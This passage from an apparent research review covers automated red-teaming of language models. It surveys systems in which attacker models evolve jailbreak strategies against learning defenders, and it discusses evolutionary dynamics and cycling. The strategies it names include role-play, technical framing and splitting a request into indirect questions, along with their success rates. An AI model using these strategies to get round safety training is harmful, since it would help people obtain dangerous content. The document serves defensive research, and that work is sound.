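Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, had an attacker describe each strategy in words before using it, which makes new strategies easier to follow. GPT-4o first extracted strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks. The attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, then used its failed attempts to revise its strategies or propose new ones, and was also trained on its successful attempts.

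The defender was a model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks. It learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. To limit forgetting, Wang and colleagues started each update from the original defender instead of the latest one.

They ran two iterations and tested the models on 100 new harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if any of eight attempts worked.

| Attacker | Defender | Attack success |
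|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 55% |
| After one iteration | Original | 73% |
| After one iteration | After one iteration | 4% |
| After two iterations | After one iteration | 9% |
| After two iterations | After two iterations | 7% |

Fiction and role-play initially made up about 25% of successful attacks, more than any other class. After one defender update, they made up less than 5%, and the largest classes were neutral technical language (24%) and indirect or hypothetical questions (22%). The overall success rate fell so much that even the classes whose share grew probably worked less often than before.

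The new leading strategies, technical framing and indirect language, had already made up about 20% and 15% of the successes in the first iteration, so much of the change could be the reweighting of existing strategies that the replicator equation describes. The clearest candidate for an invention was a strategy that splits a request into a series of indirect technical questions. It resembled a published attack that wasn't in the ten papers, though the attacker's original training data may have included that attack.

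The attacker became more capable in general. Against another hardened model, which was not used in the training, its success rate rose from 39% to 57% after the first iteration and to 60% after the second. Two iterations are too few to tell whether this improvement was leveling off.

The defender's progress took longer to appear on one unfamiliar attack, Simple Adaptive Attack, which succeeded 100% of the time against the original defender, 96% after the first update and 38% after the second. However, one of that test's two judges had rated most of the original defender's answers safe. After only the first update, the training would have appeared not to carry over to this attack.

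The attacker's ability also matters. When Wang and colleagues used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model as the attacker, it succeeded 8% of the time after one iteration, compared with 52% for a reasoning model of the same size.

### DARWIN's growing pool of strategies

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attacker's strategies in an explicit list, as double oracle does. The list grew from 50 to 200 strategies, each a reusable way to disguise a request. New candidates come from public sources, crossing and mutating existing strategies, and analysing failed attacks. A candidate joins the list only if it isn't too similar to an existing strategy and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a fixed 7-billion-parameter model.

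DARWIN's attacker can apply up to three strategies in a row, which gives about 8 million sequences. Wen and colleagues' attacker can also combine strategies, but it holds them implicitly in its weights, so later training may erase some. With up to 60 attempts per request, DARWIN's attacker succeeded on 93.7% of HarmBench requests against GPT-5.5 and 78.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attacker that chose at random from 200 strategies collected elsewhere succeeded on 25.2% against Claude, so DARWIN's advantage did not come mainly from the number of strategies.

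The defender is a guard model that labels prompts safe or unsafe before they reach a chatbot. It trained for 20 rounds on harmful and harmless requests in the attacker's latest disguises. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that different versions of the guard caught, averaged over nine tests.

| Training of the guard | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Original model | 84.7% |
| Fixed set of prompts from the final attacker | 89.6% |
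| New prompts from an attacker with a fixed list of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| Growing list, but no feedback from the guard | 91.7% |
| New prompts from an attacker with a fixed list of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Full DARWIN | 95.0% |

A fixed set of prompts produced almost half of the improvement. An attacker with a fixed list of 200 strategies also improved the guard slightly more than one with a growing list but no feedback. New strategies therefore seem most useful when the attacker adapts them to what the guard has learned.

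Qi and colleagues also tested the guard on whole families of attack that they had excluded from training. The success rate of these attacks fell from 54% when the list had 50 strategies to 26% when it had 200. With extra training but the list fixed at 50, it fell only to 49%, so most of the drop came from the wider range of strategies. However, the researchers used the same test prompts at every stage and did not adapt them to the guard.

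The final guard provided this broader protection while still passing 80% of the harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors, a test of over-refusal. A version trained without disguised harmless prompts passed 59%, and one trained without any harmless prompts passed 25%. Both versions caught more harmful prompts, probably because they had learned to flag disguised prompts whether or not they were harmful.

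Many of DARWIN's inventions came from outside the contest. When Qi and colleagues removed the public sources, success against Claude fell from 78.2% to 52.0%. When they removed crossover and mutation instead, it fell to 56.5%. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) relies on outside ideas even more openly. It searches for recent papers on jailbreaks, turns promising methods into code, and combines principles from several papers. It succeeded 28% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while four other automated methods succeeded at most 5% of the time.

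In evolutionary terms, this resembles migration more than mutation, because new strategies arrive from another population, human researchers. This is realistic, since real attackers can read the same papers, but it means these systems can't show how much an attacker and defender would invent on their own.

### A game of combined skills

In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect the attacker to stay ahead. Their attacker hides a harmful goal by combining k skills, such as metaphor, role-play or a hypothetical scenario. The defender has a limited amount of effort, c, to divide among all pairs of a goal and a skill combination. Its accuracy on a pair is the effort put into that pair plus whatever carries over from effort on other combinations, up to 1. The attacker then uses the least protected combination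 for each goal.

Suppose that nothing carries over. The defender has to spread its effort evenly over all N combinations, because the attacker would exploit any gap. It also does best to protect only the most common harmful goal and abandon the others. If that goal makes up a share p of attacks, the equilibrium is

attack success = 1 − cp/N

The number of combinations grows quickly with k. Ten skills give 10 single-skill attacks, 45 pairs and 120 triples. The table below uses a budget of 5 and a goal that makes up half of all attacks. The last column changes one assumption, so that 10% of the effort spent on each combination also protects all the others.

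| Skills per attack | Combinations | Attack success, no carry-over | Attack success, 10% carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 75% | 53% |
| 2 | 45 | 94% | 70% |
| 3 | 120 | 98% | 73% |
| No limit | No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 75% |

The defender eventually fails completely if there is no carry-over. If there is even a little carry-over to every combination, adding more combinations soon stops helping the attacker. With full carry-over, the number of combinations wouldn't matter.

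Wu and colleagues also analyse a more realistic game in which carry-over is limited. They intend this limit to rule out a single defence that covers everything, but it restricts only the total protection each combination receives. One defence could still protect every combination without breaking the limit. The attacker's long-run advantage therefore depends on an assumption about carry-over that researchers have to test.

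The more realistic game also assumes that each added skill makes the model's answer less useful to the attacker. For example, a request hidden in a metaphor inside a poem may get past the defender but produce a poem that doesn't help the attacker. Under this assumption, attackers do best with a limited number of skills, and defenders can concentrate on moderately complex attacks.

The paper's proposed defence is to deceive the attacker by giving harmless but plausible answers to some malicious requests, so that the attacker mistakes a well-protected combination for a weak one and keeps using it. The equilibrium then no longer depends on N, and the defender does as well as it would with full carry-over. But this works only if the attacker can't tell a useless answer from a useful one.

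In an experiment on GPT-3.5, Wu and colleagues let an attacker probe for weak combinations and then exploit them. With a list of two skills, 20% of attempts got past the filters and gave at least some help. The share was 31% with five skills and 45% with ten, and using pairs of skills raised it to 50%.

These results confirm that a longer list helps the attacker, but only modestly. The share of failed attempts dropped from 80% with two skills to 55% with ten. It would have dropped to 16% if the defender had to divide a fixed budget with no carry-over. The results show no sign of the collapse that the formula predicts, but they aren't a proper test of the equilibrium, because GPT-3.5's defences stayed the same throughout and some attempts failed only because the answer was useless.

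### Are new attacks really new?

This evidence could mean either that attackers can keep inventing attacks that existing defences don't cover, or that most new attacks are variants that a sufficiently general defence would stop.

Trained defenders do badly against attackers they weren't trained against, which is the best evidence that new attacks keep appearing. DARWIN's attacker succeeded 92% of the time against the defender from Wang and colleagues, while their own attacker had succeeded only 7% of the time. Against three MAGIC defenders, DARWIN's attacker succeeded between 97% and 100% of the time.

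However, DARWIN's attacker had up to 60 attempts per request, compared with eight for the original attacker. If attempts were independent, going from eight to 60 would raise a 7% success rate to at most 42%. A better attacker probably explains the rest of the difference, though the two tests also used different requests and judges.

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue for the other interpretation, hypothesising that new jailbreaks mostly recombine a common set of skills. They describe a compact dictionary of such skills that can reconstruct unseen attacks, and report that training on varied combinations of these skills protects a model against attacks it hasn't seen. DARWIN's results on excluded families also favour this interpretation.

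Reconstructing a new attack from known skills is weak evidence on its own, because almost any new sentence also consists of familiar words. Dabas and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both describe attacks as combinations of reusable skills, but they disagree on whether a defence against some combinations protects against the rest.

Both interpretations could be partly right. A defence could stop 99% of new attacks and still fail against someone who can search for the remaining 1%. The evidence so far suggests that protection carries over to many new attacks, but not to enough of them to stop an attacker who adapts.

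A better test would train defenders on 10, 20, 40 and 80 classes of attack, with the same total training, and let an adaptive attacker use only classes that no defender had seen. If most attacks are variants, the attacker's success should keep falling towards zero as the number of training classes grows. If invention is unbounded, it should level off well above zero. Some of the excluded attacks should date from after the defenders were trained, because attacks from the same period may share ideas.

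Researchers could also measure how quickly new classes of attack appear once the attacker has no access to outside sources. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method, gives the chance that the next successful attack belongs to a new class. It divides the number of classes seen exactly once by the total number of successful attacks. If 1,000 successful attacks include 30 such classes, the chance is about 3%. A figure that falls towards zero over many defender updates would suggest that the attacker is running out of new classes to find. A short run could give the wrong answer, because some of GPT-Red's classes emerged late.

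The result would depend on how researchers define a class. "Technical framing" and "neutral technical language" may be one class or two, and 200 listed strategies may exploit far fewer distinct weaknesses. Researchers could avoid relying on names by putting two attacks in the same class only if training against either one protects the defender against the other.

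## Loss of variety and loss of pressure

An attacker has to keep trying different attacks to find new ones, and it can learn from them only if some work better than others. The replicator equation assumes both conditions. It describes populations so large that a rare strategy survives in small numbers until it becomes useful again, and it uses each strategy's exact average payoff, so even a tiny advantage counts. Most language-model systems instead have one attacker and one defender, and each learns from a handful of sampled outputs at a time.

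Computer scientists who evolved programs against each other encountered both problems long before language models existed. Sometimes one strategy takes over a population and variety disappears. The populations can also disengage, meaning that one side wins so consistently that neither gets a useful training signal.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order, in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. The best known network for lists of 16 numbers used 60 comparisons. Hillis scored a population of 65,536 networks on sample lists and let the better half breed.

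One network, or a few equally good ones, soon spread through most of the population, and progress usually stopped. Also, after the first few generations, nearly all the surviving networks could sort most of the test lists, so the tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. The best network from these runs needed 65 comparisons.

Hillis then evolved the tests as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list its opponent failed to sort. If a flawed network became common, parasites that exposed the flaw spread, and the network became rarer. These runs didn't get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network used 61 comparisons.

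A developer who trains a defender on a fixed set of jailbreaks can expect a loss of pressure, because the defender learns nothing more from the set once it can handle all of them.

### When one side always wins

Evolving the tests adds a risk that they become too hard. John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock studied this problem in several papers between 2002 and 2004, and *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) brings the work together.

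In their simplest experiment, each player is a string of 100 bits, all 0 at the start, and beats any opponent with fewer 1s. Two populations of 25, again called hosts and parasites, evolve against each other, and each player meets five random opponents from the other side. The parasites have an advantage because their mutated bits become 1s with probability 75%, compared with 50% for the hosts.

In a typical run, both populations came close to the maximum after about 100 generations. Then the parasites pulled far enough ahead to beat every host. All parasites now had perfect scores and all hosts had zero, so selection could not favor any individual over others in its population, and both populations drifted through mutation. The hosts fell back to about 50 ones and the parasites to about 75, even though the parasites were still winning every contest. One such period lasted 250 generations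 and ended only by luck.

A disengaged language model shouldn't decay in quite this way. Mutation continues without selection, but a model stops changing when it has no gradient, unless other parts of its reward still provide one.

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, is to reward parasites for not winning too often. If x is a parasite's number of wins divided by the best parasite's number, its fitness is

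fitness = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

With λ = 0.75, a parasite with three quarters as many wins as the best one has a fitness of 1, while the best one has 0.89. This scoring kept the two populations engaged throughout the run. The equivalent for language models would be to reward the attacker most for prompts that the defender sometimes handles correctly.

Weaker pressure also limits how good the players become. Cartlidge measured this by letting a single population play against itself, so that it couldn't disengage. After 600 generations, the players averaged 99.1 ones under the ordinary rule, 94.8 with λ = 0.75 and 75.1 with λ = 0.5. Weaker pressure also doesn't help populations that have already disengaged. They took exactly as long to re-engage under every value of λ, because they could only do so by chance.

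Hosts that faced new random opponents every generation reached about 60 ones, roughly 30 fewer than hosts with well-matched evolving opponents but 10 more than disengaged hosts. By analogy, a varied set of ready-made attacks may train a defender better than a learning attacker that is no longer well matched to it.

### Why a batch of failures teaches nothing

Group-normalised rewards make disengagement easy to show with numbers. Suppose an attacker writes eight versions of a harmful request, earning +2 for each one the defender complies with and −2 for each one it refuses, and GRPO compares each version's reward with those of the group.

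If one of the eight attacks succeeds, the average reward is −1.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.32. The successful attack has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38, so training makes the successful one more likely. If all eight fail, the average is −2, and both the standard deviation and every difference from the average are zero. Programmers add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight succeed.

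The table shows how often a group contains both successes and failures, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Attack success rate | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

Larger groups help unless the attacker never succeeds. The table's figures also hold if success and failure rates are swapped, so an attacker that succeeds 99% of the time gets a useful group of eight only 8% of the time.

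Smaller reward terms can hide the problem. Suppose all eight attacks fail, but seven earn a bonus of 0.1 for keeping the seed's meaning and one loses 0.1 for straying from it. The advantages are then +0.38 for each of the seven and −2.65 for the other. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the small bonus as much influence as a successful attack would have, so the attacker keeps learning, but it learns only to preserve the seed's meaning.

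Liu and colleagues partly avoid this in Self-RedTeam by standardising rewards across all of a role's outputs instead of within each seed's group. If every attack on one seed fails while attacks on other seeds succeed, the failures still get negative advantages. The game signal disappears only when every attack in the batch has the same result.

### Old opponents and rare victories

Rosin and Belew proposed three remedies in 1997 and tested them on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. A hall of fame saves good players from earlier generations as opponents for later ones. Competitive fitness sharing gives a player more credit for beating opponents that few others beat, and shared sampling selects strong and varied opponents.

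A hall of fame slows the cycle in the game with two attacks and two guards but doesn't stop it. Suppose half of the defenders' opponents are current attackers and half come from a long record of past ones. Over many loops, the record averages out to the equilibrium mixture, which favours neither guard, so the defenders respond only half as strongly to the current attackers. A small loop then takes about 34 time units instead of 24, and the swings in the guards' shares are about 30% smaller relative to the attackers'.

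Training against old attacks should help more when a defender can learn to handle both old and new attacks but might forget its defence against one of them. The old attacks keep the old defence in use. Training against old defenders can also help an attacker that no longer beats the current defender, because the attacker starts to succeed sometimes again. However, it may only be relearning attacks that the current defender already handles.

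Competitive fitness sharing, also known as resource sharing, makes each opponent worth one point, split equally among everyone who beats it. If nine attackers beat the same defender with role-play, each gets a ninth of a point. A tenth attacker that alone beats a different defender gets a whole point. Rare but useful attacks therefore survive, much as they do under Yu and colleagues' bonus for rare classes of attack.

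Two varied populations can still stop putting pressure on each other. If a hundred very different attacks all fail, for example, the attacker has no basis for preferring one over another. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) compared resource sharing with reduced virulence in a matching game where specialists do well for a while but generalists are better overall. Resource sharing kept several kinds of player in each population, but the populations could settle into a stable set of mediocre specialists. Reduced virulence preserved differences in scores, which made such stalemates less likely.

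### Attacks on a fixed and a moving defender

Liu and colleagues tested directly whether a changing opponent keeps a language-model attacker's attacks varied. They trained one attacker against a fixed defender and another in self-play, where the same model also learned to defend. They then used GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 known tactics.

Against the fixed defender, 86.3% of attacks used a single tactic, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. The effective number of tactics, meaning how many equally common tactics would give the same variety, was 1.9 against the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play.

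The attacker with the fixed target also kept writing requests about disinformation campaigns, even when given seeds on very different topics. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning. Their perplexity under the original model was 24.7, compared with 8.6 for the other attacker's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Liu and colleagues take the increase as a sign of novelty, though clumsy writing would raise it too.

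Meanwhile, the share of rewrites that kept the seed's intent fell to about 60% for the attacker with the fixed target. An attacker that always wrote harmful requests would score 50%, because half of the seeds are harmful. Some of the fixed-target attacker's high success rate therefore came from changing the task.

It isn't certain that the moving target caused the extra variety. In self-play the attacker shares its weights with a defender that is also learning, which could change its attacks in other ways. Both roles also normally write out private reasoning before they act. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all, so a moving target was evidently not enough by itself.

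### Did the moving opponent produce a better defender?

For the defender, the table compares Qwen2.5-14B trained on a fixed set of attacks with the same model trained in self-play. Two versions were also trained on ordinary conversations, because safety training alone had sharply reduced the model's score on a test of open-ended instructions.

| Training | WildGuardTest attack success | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
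|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Fixed attacks, with conversation | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play, with conversation | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% |

Without the conversation examples, self-play nearly halved the success of WildJailbreak attacks compared with training on fixed attacks. Paulus and colleagues saw a similar improvement on that test when AdvGame's attacker learned to win. The defender trained on fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers to its training prompts but remained weak on unfamiliar ones. Hillis had the same problem with tests that nearly every network passed.

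However, self-play involved more training, since generating attacks increased the number of training samples by 50% and training time by 44–48%. With conversation examples included, the two methods took about the same time on Llama-3.1-8B. In the corresponding results for Qwen2.5-14B, self-play kept a clear lead on WildJailbreak but had none on DAN. It also caused slightly more over-refusal in both comparisons.

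The variety of attacks in training does not fully determine how robust the defender becomes. Self-play without private reasoning had the least varied attacker, but against its 14B defender, WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded only 30.8% of the time and HarmBench attacks 3.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the version without private reasoning answered only 53% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 94% for the full method. The narrower attacks may not be the cause, because the defender had also lost its private reasoning.

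### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues applied the full method, including the conversation examples, to five models. One was a version of Llama with its safety training removed. Each cell shows the rate before and after.

| Model | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 51.7% → 33.0% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
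| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.7% → 10.6% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 54.0% → 23.9% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 93.7% → 39.6% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

The Llama models improved most on WildJailbreak but lost more usefulness. The model without safety training became much safer but also began refusing almost a fifth of the harmless requests. Both Llama models got worse at following open-ended instructions, while the Qwen models did as well as before or slightly better.

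Those tests use fixed prompts. Liu and colleagues also tried three adaptive methods: PAIR, X-Teaming and AutoDAN, which searches for an effective prompt.

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Some of the defenders' resistance carried over to these attack methods, which they had not trained against. For the two larger models, it carried over least to X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, which is unsurprising because each training game consisted of one prompt and one answer.

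### Did the defender learn to please the judge?

Liu and colleagues offer three reasons to think that Self-RedTeam's defenders became safer and did not just exploit the judge's mistakes.

They first trained a 7B defender with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, but still used WildGuard for the tests. This defender did better than the one trained with WildGuard on eight of 11 safety measures. If the original defender had mainly learned WildGuard's mistakes, changing the training judge should have made the results worse. However, the two judges may share some mistakes.

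The second reason is that attack success still fell for every adaptive attack, even though other models judged the results. A HarmBench classifier judged PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o judged X-Teaming. Third, the defenders generally improved on four tests that come with their own labels. These labels are less independent than they seem, because a prompt's label doesn't show whether a particular answer was safe.

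Together, these checks make it likely that the improvement is real, but they don't establish how large it is. In Wen and colleagues' tests, its size depended heavily on the judge.

### Four attackers and four defenders

Self-RedTeam has no population in the evolutionary sense. Other systems keep several strategies on each side but train against only one. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) evolves written attacks and defence instructions for a system that grades student assignments, without changing any model's weights. It keeps a pool of the strongest prompts on each side, but evolves each defence against the single best attack. On real student submissions, it detected 20 percentage points more of the attacks than the previous best method, but recognised 2 points fewer of the honest assignments.

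*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses real populations. In its main task, code review, an attacker writes a change to a program that completes a legitimate task while hiding a known type of security flaw, and a defender has to tell flawed changes from clean ones. The attacker is rewarded only if the program builds, passes its tests and does the task, and a working exploit confirms the flaw. Because running the code establishes whether an attack is real, neither side can gain by fooling a judge on that point.

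The system has four attackers and four defenders, each a small set of added weights on the same frozen model. Every 50 rounds, it removes the least fit member of a population and replaces it with a mutated copy of a survivor or a cross between two survivors. Fitness combines a member's results with a bonus for being different from its peers. This is the most literal form of selection among the systems described so far, though the populations are tiny compared with those in the replicator equation.

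The populations also change how each model learns. Two attackers face the same task and the same four frozen defenders, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the other's. Suppose they earn 0.9 and 0.7 on an easy task, while the average over all tasks is 0.4. Their advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. If their rewards were compared with the overall average instead, the second attacker would also get a positive advantage, merely because the task was easy.

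This comparison fails when both attackers earn zero, as in a batch where every attempt fails. About 70% of attempts produced a valid change, so both attackers fail to produce one in at least 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. Pahwa and colleagues reduce the problem among valid attacks by scoring them with the defenders' confidence instead of a simple vote. An attack that almost fools all four defenders then scores higher than one they all detect easily.

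### Does a population beat a single pair?

Pahwa and colleagues say that a single attacker and defender collapse onto one strategy, after which learning stalls. They compared a single pair with populations given the same budget of 2,000 attempted code changes per run. The table shows the defenders' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed changes caught and the share of clean changes passed) on four unfamiliar applications. Guessing would score 50%. The last column comes from a version of the system for jailbreaks, in which attackers rewrite prompts and defenders act as guards.

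| Training | Balanced accuracy on code | Jailbreak attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 59.3% | 9.2% |
| Single pair | 61.4% | 8.2% |
| Populations, compared with the batch average | 62.5% | 5.9% |
| Populations, compared with peers on the same task | 64.8% | 4.6% |

The full population method beat a single pair on both tasks. On code, it gained 3.4 points, with 1.1 from replacing the pair with populations that learned in the ordinary way and 2.3 from comparing peers on the same task. On jailbreaks, it gained 3.6 points, with 2.3 from the ordinary populations and 1.3 from the peer comparison. Over-refusal barely changed, with 3.8% of harmless XSTest requests refused under the full method and 3.7% under the single pair.

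Equal budget here means an equal number of code changes written and run, which was the slowest part of training. The populations probably used more total computation, because four defenders had to read each change instead of one. Nobody has yet shown that a population wins when total computation is equal.

Variety produced some of the gain, but not most of it. Removing the diversity bonus and the replacement of weak members lowered accuracy on code by 1.2 points, and the attacks covered 3.2 of six dimensions of concealment instead of 5.4. Four defenders that were trained independently, without a shared contest, reached 62.2% accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary populations. With frozen attackers, accuracy was 60.8%, so training against opponents that learn does seem to help.

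Attackers and defenders showed little sign of disengagement. Later attackers evaded the original defenders 37% of the time, up from 19%, and later defenders were 89% accurate against the original attackers, up from 62%. Attackers evaded their current opponents 14% of the time on average, with no clear trend.

In a harder test, a larger model had to find 172 real vulnerabilities in whole software projects. It found 14 when trained as the defender in a single pair, 16 when trained with ordinary populations and 18 when trained with the full method. Adding six more applications to the full method's training raised its count to 23, so more varied training material helped at least as much as a better training method.

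Using populations does not produce new types of flaw, because Pahwa and colleagues fix the types in advance and attackers learn only new ways to hide them. They also release only the best defender, so an outside attacker faces one model rather than a varied population. The tests are balanced between flawed and clean changes, which makes the code reviewer look more useful than it would be in practice. On the application used for training, it catches 84% of flawed changes and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 1% of real changes were flawed, only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

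### A proposal to keep several goals apart

Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, propose a larger change but have not tested it on language models. Their evidence comes from simulated wargames, where similar methods evolved offensive and defensive strategies.

The proposed system would test every attack against every defence and combine each strategy's results into its scores. The two populations would take turns evolving. Attacks would need to succeed and be hard to detect, while defences would need to block harmful answers and avoid over-refusal.

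The system would keep these scores separate and discard a strategy only if another did at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining strategies form what is known as a Pareto set. Suppose one defence blocks 95% of attacks and refuses 10% of harmless requests, while another blocks 90% and refuses 2%. The system would keep both but discard a third that blocks 88% and refuses 5%, because the second is better on both criteria. Developers could then choose a compromise after training instead of deciding beforehand how heavily to penalise over-refusal.

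Judging attacks by several criteria could also keep selection going when every attack fails, since some failed attacks are harder to detect than others. But as with the small bonus in the batch of failures, the attackers might then improve only at what can still be measured, and produce well-hidden attacks that never work.

Raj and Deb also want to measure how much pressure each side is under. In their wargame work, they compare what a side could achieve against a cooperative opponent with what it achieves after coevolution. For an attacker, the first figure would be its success against an undefended model. A much larger gap for one side than for the other would reveal a lopsided contest, possibly before the two sides disengage.

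The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation. With 100 attacks and 100 defences, each generation requires 10,000 exchanges, each with at least one call to a language model. Raj and Deb suggest testing only a sample of opponents or predicting some of the results. Cartlidge pointed out in 2004 that Pareto sets can also grow very large, and that it isn't obvious which member to use when.

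## Telling escalation from cycling in trained models

A flat or wavy curve of attack success during training can result from either escalation or cycling. In the two-attack game, the waves come from cycling, but similar waves would appear if the attacker kept finding new attacks and the defender kept patching them. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call such curves "effectively meaningless" as a test of progress, because each side is measured against opponents that are also changing.

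In 1995, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to tell escalation from cycling. They saved the best player from each generation and later played it against earlier generations of its opponents. Full cross-play also includes later generations of opponents, as the time-shift experiments on bacteria and water fleas did.

### Two runs with the same success curve

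Suppose two training runs each save three attackers and three defenders, numbered in order of training. The cells give invented attack success rates.

| Escalating run | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker 1** | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| **Attacker 2** | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| **Attacker 3** | 90% | 70% | 50% |

| Cycling run | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
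| **Attacker 1** | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| **Attacker 2** | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| **Attacker 3** | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The usual success curve plots the diagonal, which gives each attacker's success rate against the defender trained alongside it. This curve is flat at 50% in both runs.

In the escalating run, each new attacker succeeds 20 percentage points more often against every defender, and each new defender lowers every attacker's success rate by 20 points. In the cycling run, Attacker 2 succeeds 90% of the time against Defender 1, and Attacker 3 does equally well against Defender 2, so each step looks like an improvement. But Attacker 3 succeeds only 10% of the time against Defender 1, and Attacker 1 succeeds 90% of the time against Defender 3. A developer who released Defender 3 would be exposed to attacks that Defender 2 had learned to stop.

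If the cycling run had saved only its first two attackers and defenders, it would look like a faster version of the escalating run. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) warn in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a strategy that seems simply worse than another may be part of a cycle researchers have only partly observed. Testing only against the starting models has the same weakness. Pahwa and colleagues' results against the original attackers and defenders are encouraging, but they could also arise partway through a long cycle.

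### Separating rank from cycles

Most real tables will contain both escalation and cycling. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a rating, and the result of a match depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's wins and losses against the whole population cancel out.

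"Symmetric" means that both sides choose from the same strategies, as in chess. Attackers and defenders don't, and Balduzzi and colleagues exclude generative adversarial networks for the same reason. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends the split to any two-player game by giving each side its own ratings. For a table of attack success, this gives

success rate = overall average + attacker's rating − defender's rating + cyclic remainder

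An attacker's rating is its average success against all the defenders, minus the overall average. A defender's rating is the overall average minus the average success of attacks against it. The remainder is the part of the success rates that these numbers don't account for, and it sums to zero along every row and column.

The split is unique. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the symmetric version to preferences in language-model training, gives a short proof. Averaging a player's results over all opponents removes the cyclic part, so the averages determine the ratings, and the ratings then determine the cyclic part.

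In the escalating run, the ratings on each side are −20, 0 and +20 points, and the remainder is zero everywhere. In the cycling run, all the ratings are zero. Averaging the two tables cell by cell gives a run that does both:

| Mixed run | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker 1** | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| **Attacker 2** | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| **Attacker 3** | 50% | 80% | 50% |

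The ratings are now −10, 0 and +10, so both sides are getting better on average. But the ratings account for only a third of the variation in the table (measured by squared differences from 50%), and the cycle accounts for the rest. A researcher who tested only the first and last models would find 50% in all four pairings and might conclude that nothing had happened.

### Ways to find a cycle that isn't there

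Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so differences between them shrink near those limits, which can look like a cycle. Suppose three attackers and three defenders each have ratings of 0, 2 and 4 on a log-odds scale, like chess Elo ratings. The weakest attacker then succeeds 50%, 12% and 2% of the time against the three defenders. There is no cycle, but splitting the table of raw percentages leaves remainders of up to 9 points. Converting the success rates to log odds before splitting the table avoids the problem, as long as no cell is exactly 0% or 100%.

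Sampling error also ends up in the remainder. With 100 attempts per pairing, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Researchers can rerun every pairing with fresh attempts to see whether the same pattern recurs, as it will if the cycle is real.

Conversely, a pure cycle can look like a ranking, because ratings depend on which checkpoints are in the table. If the cycling run had saved Defender 3 twice, the three attackers would average 60%, 40% and 50%, and Attacker 1 would seem strongest. Near-duplicates are likely whenever training stalls while checkpoints keep accumulating. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point using rock-paper-scissors with two copies of scissors, and propose a way to measure populations that ignores redundant copies.

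### Patterns in larger tables

With hundreds of checkpoints, researchers usually shade each cell by its result and look for patterns. Cliff and Miller expected steady progress to produce a smooth gradation from dark to light, and regular cycling to produce diagonal bands.

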